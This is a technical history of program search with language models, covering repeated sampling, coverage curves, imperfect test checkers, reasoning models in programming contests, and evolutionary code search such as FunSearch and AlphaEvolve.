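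Several readers gave the credit to Greenblatt because he had reshaped the problem until GPT-4o could handle it. He accepted some of it. His prompts contain knowledge about ARC, such as which tasks to treat separately and that connected shapes matter, and by his own estimates this helped as much as a fifteenfold increase in samples. He said that dividing the tasks into more categories, each with its own prompts and tools, would probably raise the score further but would somewhat defeat the point of the benchmark.

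Still, Greenblatt added less knowledge, and of a more general kind, than the 2020 winner, who wrote 142 grid transformations by hand. Most of Greenblatt's additions compensated for GPT-4o's poor vision, and better models could make them unnecessary. GPT-4o's own knowledge of Python and shapes worked on unfamiliar tasks where the handwritten transformations failed.

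## 2024 to 2025: why repeated sampling has diminishing returns

Greenblatt's score rose by about 3 points for every doubling of samples, and AlphaCode's by about half that. Neither experiment showed why scores rise with the logarithm of the number of samples, or how long that trend would continue. In 2024 and 2025 researchers worked out most of the answer. The shape of the curve depends on how much the problems in a benchmark differ in difficulty, and a checker that makes mistakes limits the score no matter how many samples are drawn.

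### Ten thousand samples per problem

*Large Language Monkeys*, published in July 2024 by Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues, measured coverage on five sets of problems. Three have automatic checkers: programming contest problems from AlphaCode's collection, reported issues in real software on GitHub (SWE-bench Lite), and mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The other two, GSM8K and MATH, are sets of math problems written in ordinary language with known final answers.

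The researchers generated up to 10,000 independent samples per problem. The limit was 250 for the GitHub issues, where each attempt is a long exchange with software tools. Most of their models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters.

| Model and task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, contest problems | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
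| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, GitHub issues | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

The GitHub result rose by an average of 5 points each time the number of attempts doubled. It also beat the best single-attempt system, which solved 43% of the issues, but the comparison favors sampling because it counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's own tests. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. At the same price per attempt, 250 DeepSeek attempts per issue would cost $540.

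Repeated sampling didn't help every model. The Pythia models solved no contest problems in 10,000 tries, perhaps because they had seen little code in training. The best model size also depended on the task. For the same compute, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on the mathematics problems and Lean proofs, but the larger model almost always had higher coverage on the contest problems.

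Brown and colleagues found that a curve with two adjustable constants, *a* and *b*, described most of their results:

coverage ≈ exp(-a / k^b)

It fitted poorly in some cases, most obviously on the Lean proofs, and they offered no explanation of why coverage should take this form.

### From one problem to a whole benchmark

For a single problem the arithmetic is simple. If each sample is right with probability *p*, all *k* samples fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so

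coverage = 1 - (1 - p)^k

If each sample independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem (*p* = 0.01), the chance that at least one succeeds, called coverage, is 10% after 10 samples, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. Every 69 further samples halve the chance of failure. This exponential decline is the opposite of diminishing returns on a logarithmic scale.

The formula assumes that samples are independent and that *p* stays the same. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) ran a small Llama model five times, with 256 attempts per problem in each run, and found that a problem's success rate varied between runs little more than it would by chance.

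The slow curve appears only when problems with very different values of *p* are averaged. If Gemma-2B's chance of success were 0.02% on every contest problem, it would have solved 86% of them with 10,000 samples per problem. It solved 7.1%, so its rare successes must have come from a small share of the problems.

Suppose instead that the values of *p* are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 1, with as many problems between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1. After *k* samples, the search has solved most of the problems with *p* above 1/k and few of those below it, so coverage is roughly log10(k) / 6. Each tenfold increase in samples therefore adds 100/6, or about 17, percentage points, and each doubling adds about 5 (100 × log10(2) / 6).

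An exact calculation gives the same slope. The *k*th sample is the first correct one with probability p(1 - p)^(k-1). With this even spread, the density of problems at *p* is 1/(13.8p), where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. Multiplying the two cancels the *p* in front, and integrating over all values of *p* leaves

gain from the kth sample ≈ 1 / (13.8 k)

The first sample solves about 7% of the problems, the second adds half as much, and the hundredth adds a hundredth as much. Doubling the number of samples from *k* to 2*k* therefore adds 0.693/13.8, or 5 percentage points, for any large *k*, until the number of samples approaches a million and no unsolved problems remain.

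More generally, each doubling adds 30 points divided by the number of powers of ten that *p* covers. If Greenblatt's line continued to 100%, his 3 points per doubling would mean that *p* covered ten powers of ten across the puzzles. AlphaCode's 1.5 points per doubling would mean twenty powers of ten.

ARC Prize wrote in September 2024 that accuracy will rise logarithmically with compute as long as the search has a checker that can recognise the answer, but the formula doesn't support this as a general rule. On a benchmark where every problem had *p* = 0.01, a few hundred samples would solve nearly every problem. The logarithmic trend describes a particular model on a particular set of problems selected by people.

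### The power law and the hardest problems

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the two-constant curve. They first confirmed on 128 MATH problems that failures fall exponentially on each problem separately. They then proved that, under mild assumptions, the average over a benchmark follows the curve at large *k* exactly when the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to p^(b-1). Roughly, the problems still unsolved after *k* samples are those with *p* below 1/k, and their share is proportional to (1/k)^b:

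unsolved share ≈ a / k^b

A smaller *b* means more problems are extremely hard. For the Pythia models on MATH, *b* ranges from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. Halving the unsolved share takes 36 times as many samples for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest.

The even logarithmic spread is the limiting case *b* = 0, which requires *p* to have a smallest value. The table compares it with the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to Pythia-12B. They used 10,000 samples per problem, so the last two rows extrapolate well beyond the data.

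| Samples per problem | Even spread from one in a million to 1 | Power law for Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 47.3% |
| 10,000 | 70.8% | 87.3% |
| 1 million | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

The two cases differ in how hard the hardest problems are. With the even spread, no problem has a *p* below one in a million, so ten million samples solve practically every problem. Under the power law, *p* can be arbitrarily close to zero, and going from 99% to 99.9% coverage on a large set of similar problems would take about 500 times as many samples as reaching 99%. A third possibility is that *p* is exactly zero for some problems, in which case coverage levels off below 100%.

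An experimenter who has drawn 10,000 samples and seen no success can't tell these apart. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, forecast the curve more efficiently by estimating the distribution of *p* directly instead of extending the line. On artificial data, this recovered the exponent as accurately as the usual method with 100 to 10,000 times less compute.

They also ask why so many benchmarks should have this distribution. One guess is that designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and another is that researchers are more likely to report a neat power law than a messy curve. The explanation is supported by an exception in an experiment that repeatedly tried to make models comply with harmful requests. The success rate against one Llama model rose faster than any power law, because there was no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the average.

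### Lost diversity

Training can also lengthen the tail. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes how models trained on worked examples or with reinforcement learning (which rewards correct answers) often settle on a few strategies. On some problems this makes *p* so small that repeated sampling becomes impractical.

Suppose that a model solves one problem with probability 0.1 per sample and another with probability 0.01, and that further training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.0001. With one sample, average coverage rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 1,000 samples, it falls from nearly 100% to 55%. The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer but worse for someone running a large search.

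*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in several families of models by comparing them before and after such training. It concluded that the original models could already produce the trained models' correct lines of reasoning, and that for some problems the trained models had lost the ability to produce a correct one. This conclusion concerns the training methods of early 2025 and doesn't rule out that other reinforcement learning could extend what a model can do.

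*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that the usual ways of adjusting randomness, such as raising the sampling temperature, often fail to bring back useful variety. Newer methods stop drawing samples independently. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) discusses planning the attempts before any of them begins. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) penalises samples for resembling each other. It uses diffusion language models, which build up a text by refining all of it instead of writing one token after another. Coverage improved on HumanEval and GSM8K, but the experiment stopped at 16 samples, so it provides little evidence about searches with thousands.

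### What an imperfect checker does

High coverage is useful only if the search can pick out the correct program, and its checker may accept wrong ones. Suppose that a sample is correct with probability *p*, and wrong but accepted with probability *f*. If the checker accepts every correct program, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

p / (p + f)

More sampling makes it more likely that the search returns something, but the chance that the result is right never exceeds p/(p + f), which doesn't depend on the number of samples.

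Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they classed 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of samples correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests rejected about 75% of wrong programs. On a hard task, *p* is therefore 0.13 and *f* is 0.87 × 0.25, or 0.22, and only 37% of accepted programs are correct. On an easy task the figure is 96%. These rates give the following results for a search that returns the first accepted program:

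| Samples allowed | Correct program | Wrong program | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

Sampling finishes the easy tasks almost at once, so nearly all of the extra samples go to hard tasks, where most accepted programs are wrong. Unlimited sampling raises the share of tasks that get a correct program by 16 percentage points and the share that get a wrong one by 17. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of samples is two, even if computing is free. Better tests would help far more than extra samples. If the tests accepted a tenth as many wrong programs, unlimited sampling would return a correct program for 94% of the tasks.

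The main experiments used the original tests of HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, as the checker, and much more thorough tests to judge the programs it accepted. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced more of these false positives, and several were so unreliable that even unlimited sampling couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. However, the effect came largely from tasks with poor original tests, and for some models the best number was much higher when the penalty was small.

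Checkers also reject correct programs, which is usually less serious because it only lowers *p* and makes the search longer. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected supposedly correct human solutions, in some cases because the problem allowed several answers and the tests accepted only one. Inconsistent tests are worse for a large search because they give incorrect programs many chances to pass by luck. For 11.3% of the GitHub issues, the same program could pass on one run and fail on another.

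A proof checker such as Lean practically eliminates *f*, as long as the formal statement matches what its author meant, but most programming tasks have no such checker.

### When voting and clustering help

A search can do better than p/(p + f) if it collects many accepted programs and chooses one from the largest group that behaves the same way, as AlphaCode did. On the hard tasks in the example, wrong accepted programs outnumber correct ones by 22 to 13. The correct group is still the largest if the wrong programs are split evenly among ten different mistakes. But if so many share one mistake that they outnumber the correct programs, the search chooses a wrong program.

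Extra samples improve a vote only until the ranking of the answers settles. If the model's most common answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more certain to choose it. Bay and Yearick measured this on 500 MATH problems, sampling 256 answers to each from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Coverage reached 88%, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The correct answer had an outright majority on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the model was usually wrong but its errors were spread across different answers.

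Brown and colleagues saw the same gap with a larger model and far more samples. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama 3 8B from 79.8% to 95.3%. Accuracy with voting and a learned scoring model rose only from 38.7% to 39.8%.

Clustering has worked much better on contest programs, where a system can run every candidate on any number of inputs. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) generated thousands of programs per subtask for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. It grouped them by behaviour, had a language model compare the groups in a tournament, and submitted programs from the best groups in turn. With OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120b, the score kept rising with the number of candidates and reached gold-medal level. The method still depends on test inputs written by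 a model, and programs that differ only on untested inputs end up in the same group.

### Whether logarithmic returns count as scaling

One complaint about AlphaCode's curve was that its slope was far too low. At one percentage point per doubling, going from 0% to 100% takes 2^100 samples, or about 10^30. At 20 points per doubling, it takes 32 samples. Both curves are logarithmic, but only the second is practical, and AlphaCode's 1.5 points per doubling was much closer to the first.

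The philosopher Toby Ord objects to logarithmic returns more generally, mainly with reasoning models in mind. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* calls such scaling "shockingly unimpressive", and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* says many people have misread charts with a logarithmic compute axis as more impressive than they are. In a February 2026 comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argued that such gains must end because inputs can't grow exponentially forever. He also notes that users pay for the computation used to answer each query, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all queries.

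These are good reasons not to expect sampling alone to solve hard problems, but Sutton's best examples of scaling also have diminishing returns. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. More computing power accounted for at least half of the improvement in these fields, and the amount used had grown by 38% to 145% a year since 1990. Falling prices made that growth affordable.

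Falling prices help sampling in the same way. If prices fall a hundredfold per decade, a slope of 5 points per doubling gives 33 points per decade for the same money, while AlphaCode's slope gives 10. The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen much faster. *How we chart it* cites a 2025 estimate by Cottier that it falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of about 50-fold. Much of this drop comes from better models, so the estimate doesn't predict how much cheaper hardware would help a fixed search.

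Poor returns may also be acceptable when a single answer is very valuable. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that logarithmic returns probably limit everyday use, but suggests a $100,000 query could be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

A better model can shift the whole coverage curve to the left. When *p* is small, coverage depends almost entirely on *p* times *k*, so a model with ten times the chance of solving each hard problem needs a tenth of the samples to reach the same coverage. Brown and colleagues found roughly this pattern within model families. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples, the curves had similar slopes and differed mainly in their horizontal position.

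In theory, a better guide should steepen the curve as well as shift it, because it helps most with long programs. If a guide gets each step right with probability 0.5, the values of *p* for programs of up to 20 steps span six powers of ten. At 0.8 they span only two, so if program lengths are spread evenly, each doubling of the number of samples would solve about 15 percentage points more of the problems instead of 5. The fits by Schaeffer and colleagues show some of this steepening, with *b* nearly doubling from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. But half of that increase occurs between the two smallest models, and all the fits use the same 128 mathematics problems, so they are weak evidence about programs.

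## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models need far fewer programs

AlphaCode and Greenblatt's search both relied on models that start writing their answer almost at once. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1 was rated 1673 on Codeforces, ahead of 89% of competitors, while GPT-4o was rated 808, ahead of 11%.

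o1 can also run code while it reasons. A single sample may therefore contain several drafts of a program and the results of testing them, so the number of samples no longer shows how many programs a system has tried.

### Two systems on the same six problems

OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The contest has six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks with their own points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

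The entry, called o1-ioi, combined extra training on programming with a search much like AlphaCode's. The search treated every subtask as a separate problem and sampled thousands of programs for it. (The paper gives 10,000 per subtask in one place and 10,000 per problem in another.) It then grouped the programs by their behaviour on 256 generated test inputs and ranked the groups using a learned score and test results. OpenAI tuned the ranking weights on problems from earlier olympiads.

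OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, the successor to o1. The researchers drew only 1,024 samples per problem, using a prompt that contained the whole problem, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

| System | Programs submitted per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | 50 | 213 |
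| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3, samples with the most computation | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The samples from o1-ioi included enough correct programs to win gold, but its selection method gained only 57 of the 206 points by which submitting every sample beat submitting a random selection. o3 scored higher than o1-ioi with a selection rule that requires no knowledge of the contest.

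Both models had the same problems, scoring and submission limit, and the olympiad took place after o3's training data ended. But o3 had more reinforcement learning and fresher data, and it attempted the problems after the contest, while o1-ioi competed live within ten hours. OpenAI doesn't report how much computation each sample took. Nobody ran o3 with o1-ioi's selection method, so the result shows that a better model can do without the method, but not that the method had stopped being useful.

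*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* attributes o3's success to strategies that emerged from reinforcement learning. On problems where a fast program is hard to check, o3 often writes a slow but simple second program, runs both on small random inputs and compares the outputs. The designers of o1-ioi had built a rougher version of this check by hand. In this respect the change follows Sutton's pattern, because training replaced a procedure people had designed.

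### How much o3 still searched

o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi with its full selection method and 1807 without it. But o3's rating came from a sizeable search, in which OpenAI drew 1,162 samples per problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and allowed ten submissions. An appendix to the paper lists how many samples were correct on each of 102 problems from 12 contests, so it is possible to work out what the search contributed.

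| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 46 on average |
| Ten, chosen at random | 62 on average |
| The ten that the scoring function ranked highest | 73 |
| All 1,162 | 79 |

Increasing the number of samples from one to 1,162 raised o3's coverage from 45% to 77%. That is about 3 percentage points per doubling, twice the rate AlphaCode achieved on easier problems. Ranking also worked far better than it had for o1-ioi. o3 solved 62 of its 73 problems with the first submission, including one on which only 6 of the 1,162 samples were correct. The hardest problem it solved was rated 3400 for difficulty, while AlphaCode solved none rated above 1800.

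o3 greatly extended the range of problems that search could solve, but search still failed on 23 problems because no sample was correct.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, a preview of o3 overtook explicit program search on ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks with 6 samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. Greenblatt's search had scored 43% on semi-private tasks. At 3 points per doubling of programs, it would have needed about four million programs per task to reach 75.7%.

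The preview reasoned in words and didn't run Python programs on the demonstrations. Chollet guessed that its search through chains of reasoning resembled AlphaZero's search through moves, with another model evaluating the chains.

Token counts give a better comparison than numbers of samples, because each of o3's samples used about 50,000 tokens. On the public tasks, o3 scored 82.8% with about 280,000 tokens per task. Greenblatt's method had used nearly five million tokens per task to score 50% on a subset of these tasks. Better reasoning clearly achieved more than thousands of short attempts, although a token from o3 may have required more computation than one from GPT-4o.

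Drawing more samples in the second setting added little. It took about 172 times the compute, or 7.4 doublings, and raised the score by 11.8 points, or 1.6 per doubling. Because scores rise more slowly as they approach 100%, the drop in failures is a fairer measure, and failures fell by half. At prices that ARC Prize updated in 2025, the cost per task rose from $26 to $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person.

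OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of ARC's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Explicit search and other inexpensive methods had also improved, and a large combination of entries from the 2024 competition reached 81% on the private tasks. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize tested.

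### Contests in 2025 and 2026

Since then, AI systems have gone from beating most contestants to beating all of them.

| Contest | System | Result | Best human result | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | 6th, against 330 people | 1st | not published |
| University world finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | not published |
| University world finals 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | not published |
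| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points | not published |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points | about 1,800 |

For the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI used several general-purpose reasoning models and didn't train one specially (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, 2025). It did the same at the ICPC university world finals that September. Willison quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote programs and that the experimental model chose which to submit, with no special machinery around them. The first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. The models could run their code but had no internet access. These finals are still the most recent, as the next are in April 2027.

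AtCoder is a Japanese contest site whose annual finals bring together 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. In the 2026 algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model with a small harness for using more compute on each problem, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In earlier contests it had usually solved everything within an hour, but two of these problems took longer, the first of them about three hours.

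Ratings have risen as well. In February 2026 Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had a Codeforces rating of 3455 without running any code, according to a post by the Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026). AtCoder also holds heuristic contests, where programs compete for the best score on problems with no practical exact solution. Sakana AI won one of these contests against 804 people with an agent that used several companies' models.

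*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of a winning method. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues built the system that the chip maker Nvidia ran during IOI 2026. The system wasn't an official contestant, but it had the same time limit, the same 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. It worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from each other and used their scores in the next round. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on 100 generated test inputs and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

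Most of the extra programs in the last round may have been unnecessary. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the method five more times with 200 programs in every round, and the scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495 to 545.8. The live score falls within that range.

Nvidia's system wrote about 1,800 programs per problem where AlphaCode wrote a million, but it didn't use much less computation, because it spent most of its tokens reasoning about each program. Its model averaged about 84,000 tokens per sample on the 2025 problems, or about 150 million tokens for 1,800 samples. If a 20-line program takes about 200 tokens, a million of AlphaCode's programs come to 200 million. Computation per token was also similar, since AlphaCode's largest model had 41 billion parameters and Nvidia's uses 55 billion of its 550 billion at a time. With roughly the same compute per problem, AlphaCode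 matched the median competitor on Codeforces, and Nvidia's system outscored every contestant at the olympiad.

### Trading training for search

A better-trained model needs less search to do equally well. Andy Jones measured this tradeoff in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many AlphaZero-style players of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and varied both the training compute and the amount of search at each move. A player with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until there was no more search to remove.

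AlphaCode's results give a rough estimate of the same trade-off between training and search for code. With a thousand times as many samples, its smallest model beat one that had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Each sample from the small model takes about a thirtieth of the compute, so its search used about 33 times as much compute in total. A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore replaced at most a 33-fold increase in search compute, or about sixfold for every tenfold increase in training. That is less than in Hex, though the estimate comes from one pair of models.

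More recently, Ficek and colleagues tested a small and a large model on the 2025 olympiad, with one sample per problem and with 200, counting the best score on each subtask. The small model uses 3 billion parameters at a time and the large one uses 55 billion.

| Model | One sample | 200 samples | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before contest training | 130 points | 272 points | 19 points |
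| Small, after contest training | 291 | 461 | 22 |
| Large, after contest training | 304 | 505 | 26 |

After training, the small model scored higher with one sample than it had with 200 before. Better models also gained more from each doubling of the number of samples. The theory of guided search predicts this, but AlphaCode's results had not shown it clearly. The evidence comes from only six problems, and the 200-sample scores assume that a system can submit every sample.

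Even before contest training, the large model scored 273 points with one sample per problem, almost exactly what the small model scored with 200 samples. If their answers are equally long, one sample from the large model takes about 18 times as much compute as one from the small model, so the large model needs about one-eleventh of the compute per problem to reach that score.

Training saves compute overall only if the trained model is used on many problems. Ficek and colleagues trained the small model with three passes over 1.2 million worked solutions. Training on a text takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so this took as much compute as generating nearly 11 million solutions of the same length, or searching 54,000 problems with 200 samples each. For a single olympiad, searching with the untrained model would have taken much less compute, but it would not have won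 a gold medal.

During the live contest Nvidia also gave up some accuracy per sample to generate samples faster. It stored the large model's parameters at lower precision and had the model draft several tokens at a time. This made generation 3.7 times as fast but lowered the one-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% of the points to 52.8%. If each doubling of the number of samples adds 26 points out of 600, 3.7 times as many samples would add about 8 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.6 lost.

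Jones's rate also implies how someone with many problems to solve should divide a budget. Let T be the compute used for training, S the compute used to search one problem, and N the number of problems:

total compute = T + N × S

Raising T by 1% lets S fall by about 1.2%. This saves compute as long as 1% of the training costs less than 1.2% of all the searches together, so the total is lowest when

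T = 1.2 × N × S

With the rate estimated from AlphaCode, the factor is about 0.8 instead of 1.2. In both cases, the plan that needs the least total compute uses similar amounts for training and search. Both amounts have to grow as problems get harder.

### Does learning make search unnecessary?

One reading of this history is that search is a temporary substitute for learning. AlphaCode 2 needed 100 samples to match AlphaCode's results with a million, and o3 solved most of the problems it could solve with its first submission. On this view, people search heavily only while their models are poor, and money spent on better search methods loses its value when the next model appears.

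This is true for any fixed set of problems, but people have kept moving to harder ones, where the best systems still search. OpenAI's system at AtCoder spent hours on two problems, and it needed nine submissions for the hardest problem at the 2025 world finals. According to Minaiev, OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of the AtCoder problems six months earlier, so within half a year they had become able to solve problems that defeated every human finalist.

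A second reply is that the results of search become training data. Reinforcement learning on programs is itself a program search. In the training that Ficek and colleagues describe, the model writes 16 programs for a problem, and a checker compiles and runs each one. The reward is 1 if the program earns full points and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the successful ones. The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 programs fail or all 16 succeed.

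The model can therefore learn only from problems that its search sometimes solves. If each program has a 0.01 probability of being correct, 16 attempts include a success 15% of the time. If the probability is 0.0001, they include one 0.16% of the time, and nearly all the compute used on the problem is wasted. A larger search during training would solve harder problems, which is one way better search could improve learning.

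Gains from this loop vary widely. Ficek and colleagues got most of their improvement by training a small model to imitate solutions from a stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised the small model's score from 130 to 280. Reinforcement learning on the model's own programs then added 11 points. Without the imitation stage, it added about 19 points to the original 130. They had limited compute and stopped after a few dozen training steps, so these figures are weak evidence of what a longer run would achieve. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning with most of the nearly 2,000-point rise in Codeforces rating from GPT-4o to o3, but it hasn't published how much compute or human-written reasoning went into the training.

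### Sutton on models trained on human text

The guides in all these systems learned first from code and text that people wrote. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that such models follow his lesson. He agreed that language models use massive computation, but said that they also put in a great deal of human knowledge and that the supply of human text is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then become another example of the approach his essay warns against.

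Patel suggested that learning from experience could start from a language model. Sutton saw nothing wrong with this in principle, but he said that in practice, researchers who began with human knowledge had become attached to it and then lost to methods that scaled better.

Sutton objected that a model imitating text has no goal and so cannot tell whether what it does is right. This objection applies less to contest programming than to most uses of language models, because a program either passes its tests or fails, and a model that trains on the results gets the kind of feedback he asks for. Sutton treated mathematics as a separate case, closer to planning, because a system can have the definite goal of finding a proof.

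DeepMind's Go programs are a precedent for starting with human data and later dropping it. The first version of AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and AlphaZero then did better without them. Nobody has dropped human data for general programming. AlphaCode still had human contest solutions to learn from when it was trained without GitHub code, and DreamCoder worked without human programs only in small domains that people had prepared for it.

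Chollet raised a similar objection to o3, writing in ARC Prize's announcement that it relied on human-written examples of reasoning and couldn't acquire its abilities by itself, as AlphaZero can. OpenAI reported that o3 began checking fast programs against slow ones through reinforcement learning alone, which is evidence that such a model can go beyond the examples. But o3 could invent that check only because it had already learned from people how to write both programs.

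## 2023 to 2026: searches that build on earlier programs

AlphaCode discarded every program that failed the example tests, so its later samples did not build on earlier ones. Greenblatt's ARC search included one round of repairs to failed programs, which raised the score several times as much as the same number of new samples would have. From 2023 on, researchers built searches that revise earlier programs over hundreds or thousands of rounds. They call the method evolutionary search or code evolution because it follows the loop of genetic programming, with a language model writing the changes.

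### The loop and its scores

A person supplies a scoring function and a starting program, which can be very poor. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one or more programs from a store, usually favouring high scores.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a better program.
3. Run the new program and score it.
4. Add it to the store, unless it crashed or gave an invalid output.

The loop works best when the scoring function gives partial credit. Suppose a good program needs six improvements over the starting one, and the model finds each with probability 0.1 per attempt. A model writing the whole program at once gets all six right about once in a million samples. If every improvement raises the score, the search can keep each one and work on the next, so it needs about 10 attempts per improvement, or 60 in all. A pass-or-fail checker removes this advantage because it gives no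 credit for the first five improvements.

In this idealised case, feedback changes how much a search gains from more attempts. Doubling the number of independent samples reaches programs with 0.3 more improvements, while doubling the number of attempts in the loop reaches programs with twice as many. In real problems, some improvements may help only in combination. If two of the six do, the search has to find them together, which takes 100 attempts and brings the total to 140. If none of the six helps without the others, the search again needs a million attempts. A change can also raise the score now but lead to a dead end later, so most systems keep some lower-scoring programs that differ from the best ones.

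### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, the first of these systems to improve on a well-known mathematical result. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, without putting three in a line. Such a set of points is called a cap set. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

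The researchers wrote a short program that adds points one at a time, always choosing the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same priority. Each prompt contained two earlier functions in order of score and left space for the model to write a third. FunSearch stored the programs in separate groups called "islands". Every four hours, it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a good program from a surviving island.

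FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report using on the order of a million samples for their results, and only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set that large. At that rate, 24 runs give an even chance of at least one success.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. It used the stronger Gemini 2.0 models and let them change whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines, where FunSearch had evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method of 1969 takes 49. Some methods needed fewer, but unlike Strassen's, they could not be applied repeatedly to blocks to multiply larger matrices. AlphaEvolve improved a numerical search program through 15 successive changes, and that program found the new method.

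According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. The reduction in compute may be much smaller, because AlphaEvolve can use around 100 compute-hours to test one program, while FunSearch was limited to about 20 minutes on one processor. At those limits, testing a million FunSearch programs would take about 330,000 hours, and testing 5,000 AlphaEvolve programs would take 500,000. Most tests are probably far shorter, but the number of programs tested is a poor measure of how much compute a search uses.

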